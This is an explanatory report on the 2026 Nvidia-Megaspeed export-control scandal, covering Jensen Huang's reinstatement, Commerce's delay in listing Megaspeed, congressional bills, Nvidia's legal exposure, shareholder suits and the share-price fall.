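Supporters mostly argued that Nvidia and much of the AI industry depended on him. Nvidia invests in many of the companies that buy its chips, and Nolan reports that some investors feared this support would weaken without him. Elon Musk lobbied for his return, and many current and former employees signed a petition. Paul Graham, founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that "everyone in tech" except the board thought it had made a huge mistake.

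Investors clearly agreed. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the day of the announcement, at $165.57, recovering a little over a third of what they had lost since reaching $239.24 in October. Investors were probably also reacting to the news that the administration supported Nvidia, so the whole gain should not be attributed to Huang's skill as a manager. The share price is also very weak evidence of whether he had been honest with the directors.

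Critics objected to the timing of Huang's reinstatement and to Trump's pressure on the board. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the administration's rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act". Lawmakers in both parties criticised the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026).

The objection about timing is hard to answer. The board said its discussions with Huang had satisfied it about his "candor", but he had reportedly misled it about this relationship only weeks earlier, and the lawyers it had hired had not finished their work. The directors changed their minds in six days without announcing any findings. They could have left Kress in charge until the investigation ended. In their defence, that might have taken months, while the company's shares were falling and the president, its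 largest political risk, wanted Huang back.

The pressure on the board is a longer-term problem. Nvidia needs licences from the same administration that helped choose its chief executive, and directors who gave way once may find it harder to remove him if the investigation goes badly. Huamani and Madhani compare the episode to OpenAI's reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023, days after its board removed him. OpenAI's employees and investors applied the decisive pressure in that case, and they had no say over export licences.

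Congress has continued its own inquiries. Three House committees were due to interview Huang on 1 December, according to AFP's *Alice Huang had contact with China spy agency during Nvidia boss affair* (2026). He testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

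## Why Commerce listed Megaspeed only in November 2026

Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. The most likely reason for the delay is that Commerce stopped adding companies to the Entity List in late 2025 to protect a trade truce with China. In November 2026 the truce was still in force, the criminal investigation was still open and Howard Lutnick was still commerce secretary. But by then the Nvidia scandal had made Megaspeed widely known, and members of both parties in Congress wanted to know why it was not on the list.

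The first few months of the delay need little explanation, because BIS agents had only just visited the company. According to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an Axios report that relies on unnamed sources, White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce to act in autumn 2025. The year or so between then and the listing still needs explaining.

### Protecting the criminal investigation

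A listing can hinder a criminal case by alerting suspects, who may then move hardware or destroy records. The Justice Department reportedly asked for the case, which would explain why BIS agents stopped work on their inquiry. But listing a company is a separate decision, and the request does not show that prosecutors asked Commerce to delay it.

The investigation also had little secrecy left to protect. Agents had questioned Alice Huang in June 2025, and The New York Times published a long investigation of Megaspeed that October. BIS then listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open. Prosecutors may have objected at first and changed their minds once the scandal broke, but there is no public evidence of this. A reason specific to Megaspeed also would not explain why BIS listed no other company for 13 months.

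### Avoiding friction with China

Axios's sources said Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Trump gave reporters a similar reason on 16 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*: "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China".

This explanation fits the dates well. BIS added 61 organisations to the list in September and October 2025. On 1 November 2025 the United States announced its trade deal with China, under which it suspended the Affiliates Rule, and BIS then added no more until it listed Megaspeed. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Commerce was holding off on listing more than 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

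The truce with China explains the delay a little less well for Megaspeed. The company is registered in Singapore and its nominal owner is Singaporean, so listing it should have offended Beijing less than listing DeepSeek. The truce also did not prevent the eventual listing, which even included an Alibaba subsidiary. Earlier that month the administration had extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so it evidently thought it could list these companies and still keep the truce. It might have been able to do so a year earlier.

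### Bessent's accusation and Lutnick's answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce on CNBC on 13 November, the day after Jensen Huang resigned. He said that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", as quoted by Mollman (2026), in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*. (Some later reports have "had the pen". War is the Defense Department, and USTR is the Office of the US Trade Representative.)

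Commerce drafts and publishes the rules, but a majority of the End-User Review Committee can outvote it on additions to the list. The trade representative has no seat, but if Treasury took part, Treasury, Defense and State would have three of the five votes. If it did not, Defense and State would have two of four and would need the Energy Department's vote for a majority. So for months Bessent's allies may have had the votes to list Megaspeed. It is unclear whether any of them formally proposed it. They may have been reluctant to overrule a colleague who has been close to Trump for decades.

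Bessent is also not a neutral source on Lutnick. Both men wanted to be Treasury secretary, and they have clashed over trade policy since Trump chose Bessent.

According to Axios's sources, Bessent had already confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. He asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick answered, "I don't know. I'll look into it." Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer called the account false and said the two men "had no such conversation". Bessent would not discuss it, telling CNBC, "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room."

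The same sources said Lutnick had received a memo about Megaspeed from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Curi and Caputo date the memo to May 2026, before a trip to China. Other officials repeatedly warned Jeff Kessler, the head of BIS, who reportedly replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." If these accounts are right, Commerce's leaders knew about the concerns and chose not to act.

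Commerce's denial concerns one conversation and does not explain why the listing took so long. Lutnick may have to explain the delay to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, a week later than the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, first proposed.

Trump has defended Lutnick. As Trump left for Asia on 16 November, he said that he understood "both sides" of the dispute between Lutnick and Bessent, and that one of them wanted "to be friendly with China" while the other wanted "a blowup". He also ruled out firing Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* (2026). Four days earlier, Reuters had reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to remove Lutnick, though a White House official told the agency that Trump had "complete confidence" in him.

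The Washington Post, however, reported that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions on chip exports, and that Lutnick had resisted each time because he feared a trade war. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's defence of Lutnick, unless Trump gave the orders without insisting on them. The report concerned chip restrictions in general, so Trump may never have told Lutnick to list Megaspeed.

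Some of the reluctance at Commerce may have come from commercial concerns rather than worry about Beijing's reaction. The New York Times reported that Trump officials had asked the US company Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese technology group Tencent. Kessler told them Lutnick was concerned that cancelling would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

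### The Lutnick family's business interests

Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald until he joined the cabinet in February 2025, and his sons now run it. On 15 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the firm has dealings with several data centre companies in Southeast Asia that the rules Lutnick was drafting could affect.

Bitdeer, a Singapore company and Cantor client, will operate a data centre in Malaysia called A201. It plans to supply computing power to Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* (2026). The centre is due to open in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Times called the arrangement "legal and profitable", as quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick’s Chip Rules Could Boost Family Business* (2026).

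The newspaper also said there was no evidence that Cantor's investments had influenced Lutnick, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). Commerce says he divested and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor calls the claims inaccurate. Lutnick transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. The main federal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official's spouse and minor children but not adult children, so he could have followed the rules while his family still stood to gain.

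These interests would more plausibly motivate opposition to limits on remote access than protection of Megaspeed. None of the reports describes Megaspeed as a Cantor client, and firms such as Bitdeer might gain if a competitor lost its suppliers. The November interim rule, by contrast, could require a licence for A201 to serve Tencent on a large scale.

House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) also asked Cantor's chairman, Brandon Lutnick, about the firm's Nvidia shares. They wrote that Cantor cut its holding by about 49 percent between September 2025 and March 2026, while officials were examining whether Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang. Cantor says the holding fell because clients closed swaps, which are contracts that pay a client the gains on a share the client doesn't own. This explanation is plausible, because a firm that sells a swap often buys the shares to cover itself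 and sells them when the contract ends. Cantor still held hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock when the scandal broke, which is some evidence against a sale based on inside knowledge.

The size of the original stake is uncertain. The letter puts it at more than 3.5 million shares, worth over $1.3 billion when Lutnick took office. That would be about $370 a share, more than twice Nvidia's share price at the time. The total may include options, or one of the figures may be wrong.

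### Influence by Nvidia

There is no public evidence that Nvidia asked Commerce not to list Megaspeed. The company has long lobbied for looser controls, and its general counsel contacted the agents who were investigating Megaspeed, but the reported contact was about the investigation.

Nvidia would also have lost few if any sales from a listing, because it had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, although the listing would have drawn attention to earlier sales. Nvidia's influence also doesn't explain well why Commerce held back on more than 100 other companies. Its general lobbying may have made Commerce more cautious about chip controls, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the department's worries about China.

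### Pressure from Congress

Republicans joined Democrats in criticising Commerce. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said Lutnick should explain "in front of God and country" why he had chosen to sell advanced chips. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan complained that BIS had been slow to brief lawmakers.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, challenged Lutnick in a letter to explain why his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. She argued that the delay and Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad put the US lead in technology at risk, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Democrats cannot yet compel Lutnick to answer, but they will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of Congress in January.

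The House Democrats went further in their letter to Cantor, writing that Lutnick's actions "may have allowed" Chinese organisations to obtain or use billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. The published dates make this doubtful. Shipments of advanced chips to Megaspeed had stopped by late July 2025, a month or more before other officials reportedly began pressing for a listing. Listing the company that autumn would have done little about chips that had already arrived.

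In the week before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed. It would also have restricted the company in the interim, so Commerce could no longer have protected it by waiting. The bill showed that a Republican was willing to take control of the timing from a Republican administration, although it could not have forced a decision in November because both houses would have had to pass it first.

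### The three bills and the defence bill

Lawmakers from both parties are also backing three broader bills. The table describes the bills as introduced, and negotiators may have changed the texts since.

| Bill | What it would do | Relevance to a case like Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Make Commerce notify Congress before it licenses advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and give Congress 30 days to block the sale | Small, because suppliers sold to Megaspeed without licences |
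| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and require exporters to report signs of diversion | Large, because officials could check where servers were without relying only on visits |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, and extend US controls to their companies' equipment if they refuse | None, because it concerns making chips |

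Congress might rarely manage to block a sale under the AI Overwatch Act, since the president could veto its resolution.

As of 24 November, the three bills were on course to be attached to the annual defence bill and could pass within weeks, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. OpenAI and other leading AI developers support them. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law, but negotiators can still remove it. In December 2025 they left out the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip bill that Nvidia had opposed.

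Bessent wanted Megaspeed listed but opposes new legislation. On 15 November he argued that the government already had the powers it needed, according to a Politico report summarised by 蕃新聞. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just need them enforced". This gave the administration another reason to list Megaspeed quickly, since every week of delay made it harder to argue that existing powers were enough.

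### From 16 to 23 November

The administration took several steps in the week before the listing:

- **16 November:** Commerce announced the November interim rule and said that it was "written by and at the direction" of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. Trump left for Asia the same day.
- **16 or 17 November:** Commerce and Justice published their joint statement on the Megaspeed investigation. 蕃新聞 gives the earlier date and the Justice Department the later one.
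- **21 and 22 November:** Administration officials worked on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia.
- **23 November:** Nvidia's board announced in the morning that it had reinstated him. BIS filed the listing at 4:15 pm.

Departments very rarely announce that others wrote their rules. The statement suggests that the Treasury and the National Security Council had taken over at least part of chip policy from Lutnick. It may also have helped him, because The New York Times had reported the day before that he was writing rules that could affect a client of his family's firm.

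The joint statement was more clearly favourable to Lutnick. The departments credited Commerce's work on Megaspeed under his leadership, although the inquiry began in 2024, before he took office. But they did not explain why the company was still not on the Entity List. Commerce could answer that criticism only by listing Megaspeed, and BIS did so a week later.

The listing and Huang's return were announced hours apart, and the administration was involved in both. The timing has led to speculation that they were connected, but no official has said publicly that one depended on the other.

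The administration may have wanted to look tough on Megaspeed on the day it helped restore Huang. Officials may also have delayed the listing until after Nvidia's board voted, to avoid unsettling the directors. Both theories are plausible, but the only public evidence for either is the timing.

A simpler possibility is that the listing was already in preparation. BIS had to prepare entries for seven companies, with their aliases and addresses, and the committee had to approve them. Officials probably could not have done this in the few hours after the board's announcement. Pressure for a listing also began long before Huang resigned. The release time, 4:15 pm, is standard for special filings in the Federal Register. The decision to list Megaspeed was therefore probably separate from the decision to help Huang, though officials could still have chosen the day with his return in mind.

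Officials may also have preferred to list an Alibaba subsidiary after Trump's trip, which was due to end with a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. But on the day Trump left, they announced the interim rule, which affects far more Chinese companies than the listing does, so they do not seem to have made much effort to avoid upsetting Beijing before the meeting.

### China's response

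On 17 November, six days before the listing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the interim rule a typical example of economic coercion and said it departed from the consensus between the two countries. He said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, but The Jerusalem Post does not report what those would be.

The listing is a smaller measure, but it names a subsidiary of one of China's best-known companies, and Beijing could object to it on the same grounds. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027 unless the United States extends it again, and China may raise the listing in any talks about an extension.

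## Nvidia's legal and commercial exposure

Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the listing costs it almost nothing in new sales. Its exposure comes mainly from the chips sold before then and from what it told investors at the time. No prosecutor had announced charges against Nvidia by early December 2026, and Huang has told Congress he believes the company complied with export law.

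### What Megaspeed was worth to Nvidia

Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of advanced chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a letter to Huang published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The letter cites The Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg estimated at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's total revenue over those 16 months was roughly $200 billion.

| | Bloomberg's estimate | Figure in the Senate letter |
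|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's purchases | $4.6 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's revenue at the time | About 2 percent | About 6 percent |
| Same monthly pace, as a share of Nvidia's latest quarter | Under 1 percent | About 2 percent |

The higher figure, $12 billion, is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's accounts. The company had total assets of just under $3 billion at the end of 2024, so it would have had to receive about $9 billion of chips in the next six months. At Bloomberg's average price, $12 billion would buy some 350,000 chips, which would need around 500 megawatts of power, several times the capacity reporters have found in Megaspeed's leases. The total may include unfilled orders. If it doesn't, investigators have to account for far more chips than Bloomberg counted.

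Nvidia has more than replaced the revenue it earned from Megaspeed. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, half a year after the last known shipments of advanced chips to Megaspeed. Its revenue rose to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Demand for its chips has exceeded supply for much of this period, so it could probably sell Megaspeed's share to other customers.

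Southeast Asia matters more to Nvidia than this one customer, but the company publishes no good measure of its sales there. In the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about $23.6 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, up from $6.8 billion the year before. Shipments to Singapore itself accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue, because customers used the city to centralise their invoices. Some of the products billed there but shipped elsewhere went to Malaysia, and some left the region. The five-country licence requirement puts only part of Nvidia's regional business at risk, since it exempts many US cloud companies.

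### When a chipmaker is liable for a customer's diversion

A company that lawfully sells a chip is not automatically responsible if the buyer later smuggles it. Its liability depends on whether the original sale needed a licence and on what the company knew.

BIS can impose a civil penalty on an exporter that ships without a required licence, even if the exporter made an honest mistake. This would matter if Megaspeed's ultimate parent turned out to be Chinese.

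When a sale needs no licence, the seller is normally liable only if it knew that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. As with the remote-access control, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored warning signs or avoided asking questions. A sales manager who suspects that servers are going to Shenzhen and tells the team not to ask could therefore have knowledge.

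Under BIS guidance, a supplier can generally rely on what a customer tells it unless the supplier sees a red flag. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for advanced chips. Two of them arguably apply to Megaspeed: starting to order such chips only after the October 2022 controls, and having unclear ultimate ownership.

When Nvidia sells GPUs to Aivres, a server maker in California, the chips stay in the United States, so Nvidia has not exported anything. Aivres is the exporter when it ships the finished servers to Malaysia, and it is responsible for any licence. But the EAR also prohibit selling an item that will be exported if the seller knows that a violation is about to occur. Selling through a server maker therefore considerably protects Nvidia from liability for honest mistakes, but much less if it knew what the buyer was doing.

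### What Nvidia knew, and when

**November 2023 to late 2024.** Nvidia made Megaspeed a cloud partner days after Megaspeed was sold to Swiftdata. Basic checks would have shown that the company used to belong to a Chinese games business, was new to AI and had very little money. Nvidia's compliance team looked into the ownership and concluded that it was outside China, but it is unclear when. A check in 2023 would be a good defence for the sales that followed, but one made only after Commerce began asking questions would not help much with earlier sales.

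Nvidia may also have known that most of Megaspeed's customers were Chinese. Renting computing power to them was lawful under BIS's published position, so knowing this would not mean Nvidia knew of a violation. It might still have led a careful supplier to ask who owned Megaspeed.

**December 2024 to April 2025.** The Information reported on 19 December 2024 that Commerce had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. If this is right, Nvidia knew of a regional problem by then. The request for checks also helps Nvidia, because it shows the company was not avoiding the facts. The report did not establish that Nvidia had specific concerns about Megaspeed.

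The period from May to July 2025 is the most dangerous for Nvidia. A request from federal investigators for a customer's sales records is one of the clearest red flags, though it does not prove that the customer did anything wrong. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June, and The New York Times found that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July. Prosecutors would want to know what Nvidia supplied to Aivres after the request arrived, and whether it knew that any of those chips were meant for Megaspeed. Servers that Aivres had already built would be less of a problem, since Nvidia no longer controlled them.

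Jensen Huang's own knowledge matters too, because courts generally treat what an executive learns on the job as known to the company. He testified that he was in "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months ago, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority. Megaspeed also became a partner in late 2023. Jensen Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

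There is no public evidence that Nvidia knew of a violation, and no public proof that Megaspeed committed one. Prosecutors would have to establish that Megaspeed did so before they could accuse Nvidia of knowing about it.

### Penalties and the Cadence case

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under its guidelines, the amount depends largely on how serious the conduct was and whether the company reported it before officials found out. For one unlawful sale of $100 million, the starting point would be:

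| | Company reported it first | Officials found it first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
| Egregious violation | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million |

Nvidia has probably lost its chance at the lower penalties for self-reported violations in the Megaspeed case, because Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024. Nvidia could still qualify if it discovers and reports a violation that officials don't know about.

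A wilful violation is a crime, with penalties that include a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is harder than showing that a company ignored warning signs. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, but it is very unlikely to do this to Nvidia given how much the US economy depends on its chips.

If every sale in Bloomberg's estimate had been unlawful and BIS held Nvidia responsible for all of them, the maximum civil penalty would be $9.2 billion. That is about 8 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Any actual penalty would probably be far smaller, partly because Aivres exported most of the servers.

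The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so it has until mid-2029 to bring one over sales from mid-2024. The current presidential term ends before then, and the assurances this administration gave Nvidia's board about Huang do not bind the next administration.

The case against Cadence Design Systems shows what evidence of knowledge can look like. In July 2025 the Californian maker of chip-design tools agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold the university about $45 million of hardware, software and designs through a customer with a different name. Employees in China knew that the customer was the university, and one told colleagues to avoid using the university's name in English.

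Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when it bought its servers, and nobody has published a comparable message from inside Nvidia. But Cadence was liable for what employees of a foreign subsidiary knew, even though they hid some of it from colleagues elsewhere. Nvidia could face the same problem if someone in its Asian sales teams knew more about Megaspeed than its compliance team in California did.

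### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's main argument is that the government never formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific customer or product. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed voluntarily and that the block is still in place.

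This is a good answer to critics who say Nvidia defied the government. It is less useful against the accusation that the company ignored warning signs, because the knowledge standard applies whether or not BIS has sent a letter. The block was also hardly spontaneous, though legally voluntary, since it came a month after Commerce asked for the sales records.

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate, describes a global compliance team that evaluates sales, carries out due diligence and looks for red flags. Nvidia has also said its staff visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion. Huang says Nvidia will cooperate with any government inquiry and continue its own investigation of Megaspeed.

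His central statement is that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This does not rule out that Nvidia was aware of a high probability of diversion without firmly believing it, and the EAR treat such awareness as knowledge.

Huang was also more cautious in the Senate than in his House interview on 1 December. In his prepared statement for the House, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his Senate statement, he did not repeat the claim about export laws. He said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent media reports had raised more questions. His lawyers may simply have wanted safer language after the House interview. According to Gioino, Gregory Meeks,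 the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang admitted this publicly in the Senate two days later.

According to the majority's summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done, or why it had stopped selling. He said he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations". He repeatedly said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Chief executives of companies this size normally delegate those checks, but Huang's inability to say why Nvidia cut off such a large customer is harder to explain. Teter was due to give his own interview the next day.

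The two Republican chairmen who questioned Huang accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The phrase resembles the legal test, but it was a political criticism, not a legal finding. The chairmen also highlighted testimony that Huang routinely deletes his messages. Many executives do this, and it would become a serious legal problem only if he deleted relevant messages after he had a duty to keep them.

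Huang denies giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. In its first summary, the committee said she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China at least once. In the later release, it said only that she "could have had access". The difference matters because, under the EAR, an opportunity to see controlled technology does not count as an export unless someone actually sees it.

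Besides the compliance officer and board committee Nvidia had already announced, Huang told senators about a new vice president of global intelligence and a technology called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. When Nvidia described its monitoring software in December 2025, installing it was optional, so a smuggler could presumably decline. Nvidia's chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, which gives security more weight but puts it under an executive whom the board is still investigating.

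### Weak controls and shipments in Taiwan

On 4 December Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could not file its quarterly report on time. It blamed "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, saying senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia plans to file within the five-day extension the rules allow.

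The problems were that senior managers had not disclosed relationships that the conflict-of-interest policy required them to report, and that staff had not passed on complaints made to a hotline, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions that its controls were effective, and investors can no longer rely on the auditor PwC's opinion on those controls in the last annual report. Withdrawing these conclusions does not withdraw the accounts themselves, and Nvidia has not announced that any of its revenue figures were wrong.

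According to the same newsletter, Nvidia is also re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules. It's unclear what the products were or who received them. If Nvidia itself shipped them without a required licence, BIS could penalise the company even if it couldn't prove that anyone knew of the violation. BIS could therefore find it easier to build a case over these shipments than over the Megaspeed sales, which went through a server maker.

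The board's investigators are now checking for breaches of export rules as well as conflicts of interest. Dina reports that they are also examining a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro. Super Micro builds servers with Nvidia's chips, so the relationship raises questions about how Nvidia managed a supply-chain partner. The board has not announced any findings about Puri.

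### The Singapore figure

The SEC is reportedly looking at a separate accounting issue. Nvidia had reported revenue by billing location, but in the quarter that ended in October 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of where its revenue came from.

The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and Banking committees asked in their letter whether Nvidia had made the change to hide its dealings with Megaspeed. The timing is awkward, because Nvidia knew by then that Commerce was investigating its former customer. But Nvidia's explanation is plausible, since the old Singapore figure mostly reflected where customers handled their invoices. It also probably never included Megaspeed's chips if Nvidia sold them to Aivres in California and billed it there.

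US accounting rules generally require a company to disclose a customer only if it provides at least 10 percent of revenue. Megaspeed was below that threshold even on the highest estimate. Nvidia could still have misled investors if it made false statements about Megaspeed, as shareholders allege.

### The shareholder suits

A shareholder filed the first proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang on 9 November, alleging that they misled investors about national security concerns and risks to the company's reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. The complaint also challenges Nvidia's statements about diversion and Huang's description of the company's dealings with Megaspeed as "normal", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026). A second complaint followed on 13 November, according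 to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page where the law firm Hagens Berman seeks clients for the case.

The proposed class covers people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024, the day of The Information's report, and 12 November 2026, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. No court has certified the class, and investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case (Levine, 2026, *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*).

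The plaintiffs have to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, and that the speaker knew it was false or misleading or was reckless. Huang's claim in Taipei in mid-May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" is an obvious target. He made it the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records and five months after The Information's report. If he knew about the request or the report when he spoke, the claim would be difficult to defend. His lawyers could argue that an inquiry is not evidence of diversion, and that he had seen no proof that any particular chip had reached China.

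Other shareholders have filed derivative suits on Nvidia's behalf, in which any money recovered goes to the company. Steve Schnipper filed one on 18 November against Huang, Kress and current and former directors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026). He alleges that Nvidia's public filings, including the documents it sent shareholders before votes, were false or misleading about Megaspeed. He also wants the defendants to contribute to anything Nvidia has to pay investors in a class action.

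Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes another suit, which accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags. Large share sales alone are weak evidence, because executives often schedule them months in advance. Huang's 2025 sales followed a plan from that March, two months before Commerce's request.

All these claims are allegations. Derivative suits often fail early, because a shareholder usually has to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Showing this may be easier than usual here, since the board reinstated Huang before its investigation was complete.

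### The share price

The scandal has cost shareholders far more than any likely export penalty would. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in under two months.

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Peak | $239.24 |
| 20 November | Last trading day before Huang's reinstatement | About $124 |
| 23 November | Board announces his reinstatement | Opened at $165.57 |
| 4 December | Nvidia says its quarterly report will be late | Fell 7.8 percent |

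The price for 20 November is inferred from the 33 percent rise at the next opening. The figure for the fall on 4 December comes from Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), which notes that Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006. Three days before the fall, Kress told an investor conference that the company was "well into completing" the report.

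BIS filed the listing 15 minutes after the stock market closed on 23 November, so it played no part in that day's recovery. Investors had little reason to worry about losing a customer that Nvidia no longer supplied.

Nvidia, which has about 24 billion shares, lost roughly $2.8 trillion in market value between the peak and 20 November. The plaintiffs could recover far less than that, because they have to separate losses caused by misleading statements from those caused by other news, such as Huang's departure. US law also caps damages using the average share price in the 90 days after the truth comes out, so a rise in the share price this winter would reduce what Nvidia might owe.

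### Requests from Congress

Members of both parties in Congress want information from Nvidia. On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Six days later, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia for a briefing. He questioned its compliance with export law and "the robustness and efficacy of the company's security controls" in the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*.

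At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, "no matter how tangential" (transcript in Hendrix). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged at the hearing that Huang had lied to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China. Scott had already sent Commerce a similar demand for its own records, including a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had issued since January 2025. If that list includes a letter to Nvidia about Megaspeed, Nvidia loses its main defence. If it doesn't, Nvidia has a stronger case, and Commerce will have to explain why it investigated Megaspeed for so long without formally restricting sales to it.

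The Democratic senators asked Nvidia the most detailed questions in their letter of 2 December. They want its revenue from Megaspeed by product, a list of its Singapore customers, the countries to which it shipped those customers' chips, and an explanation of how it reported the sales to the tax authorities. A full answer should show whether the $4.6 billion or the $12 billion figure is closer to the truth. Nvidia has until 14 December to reply.
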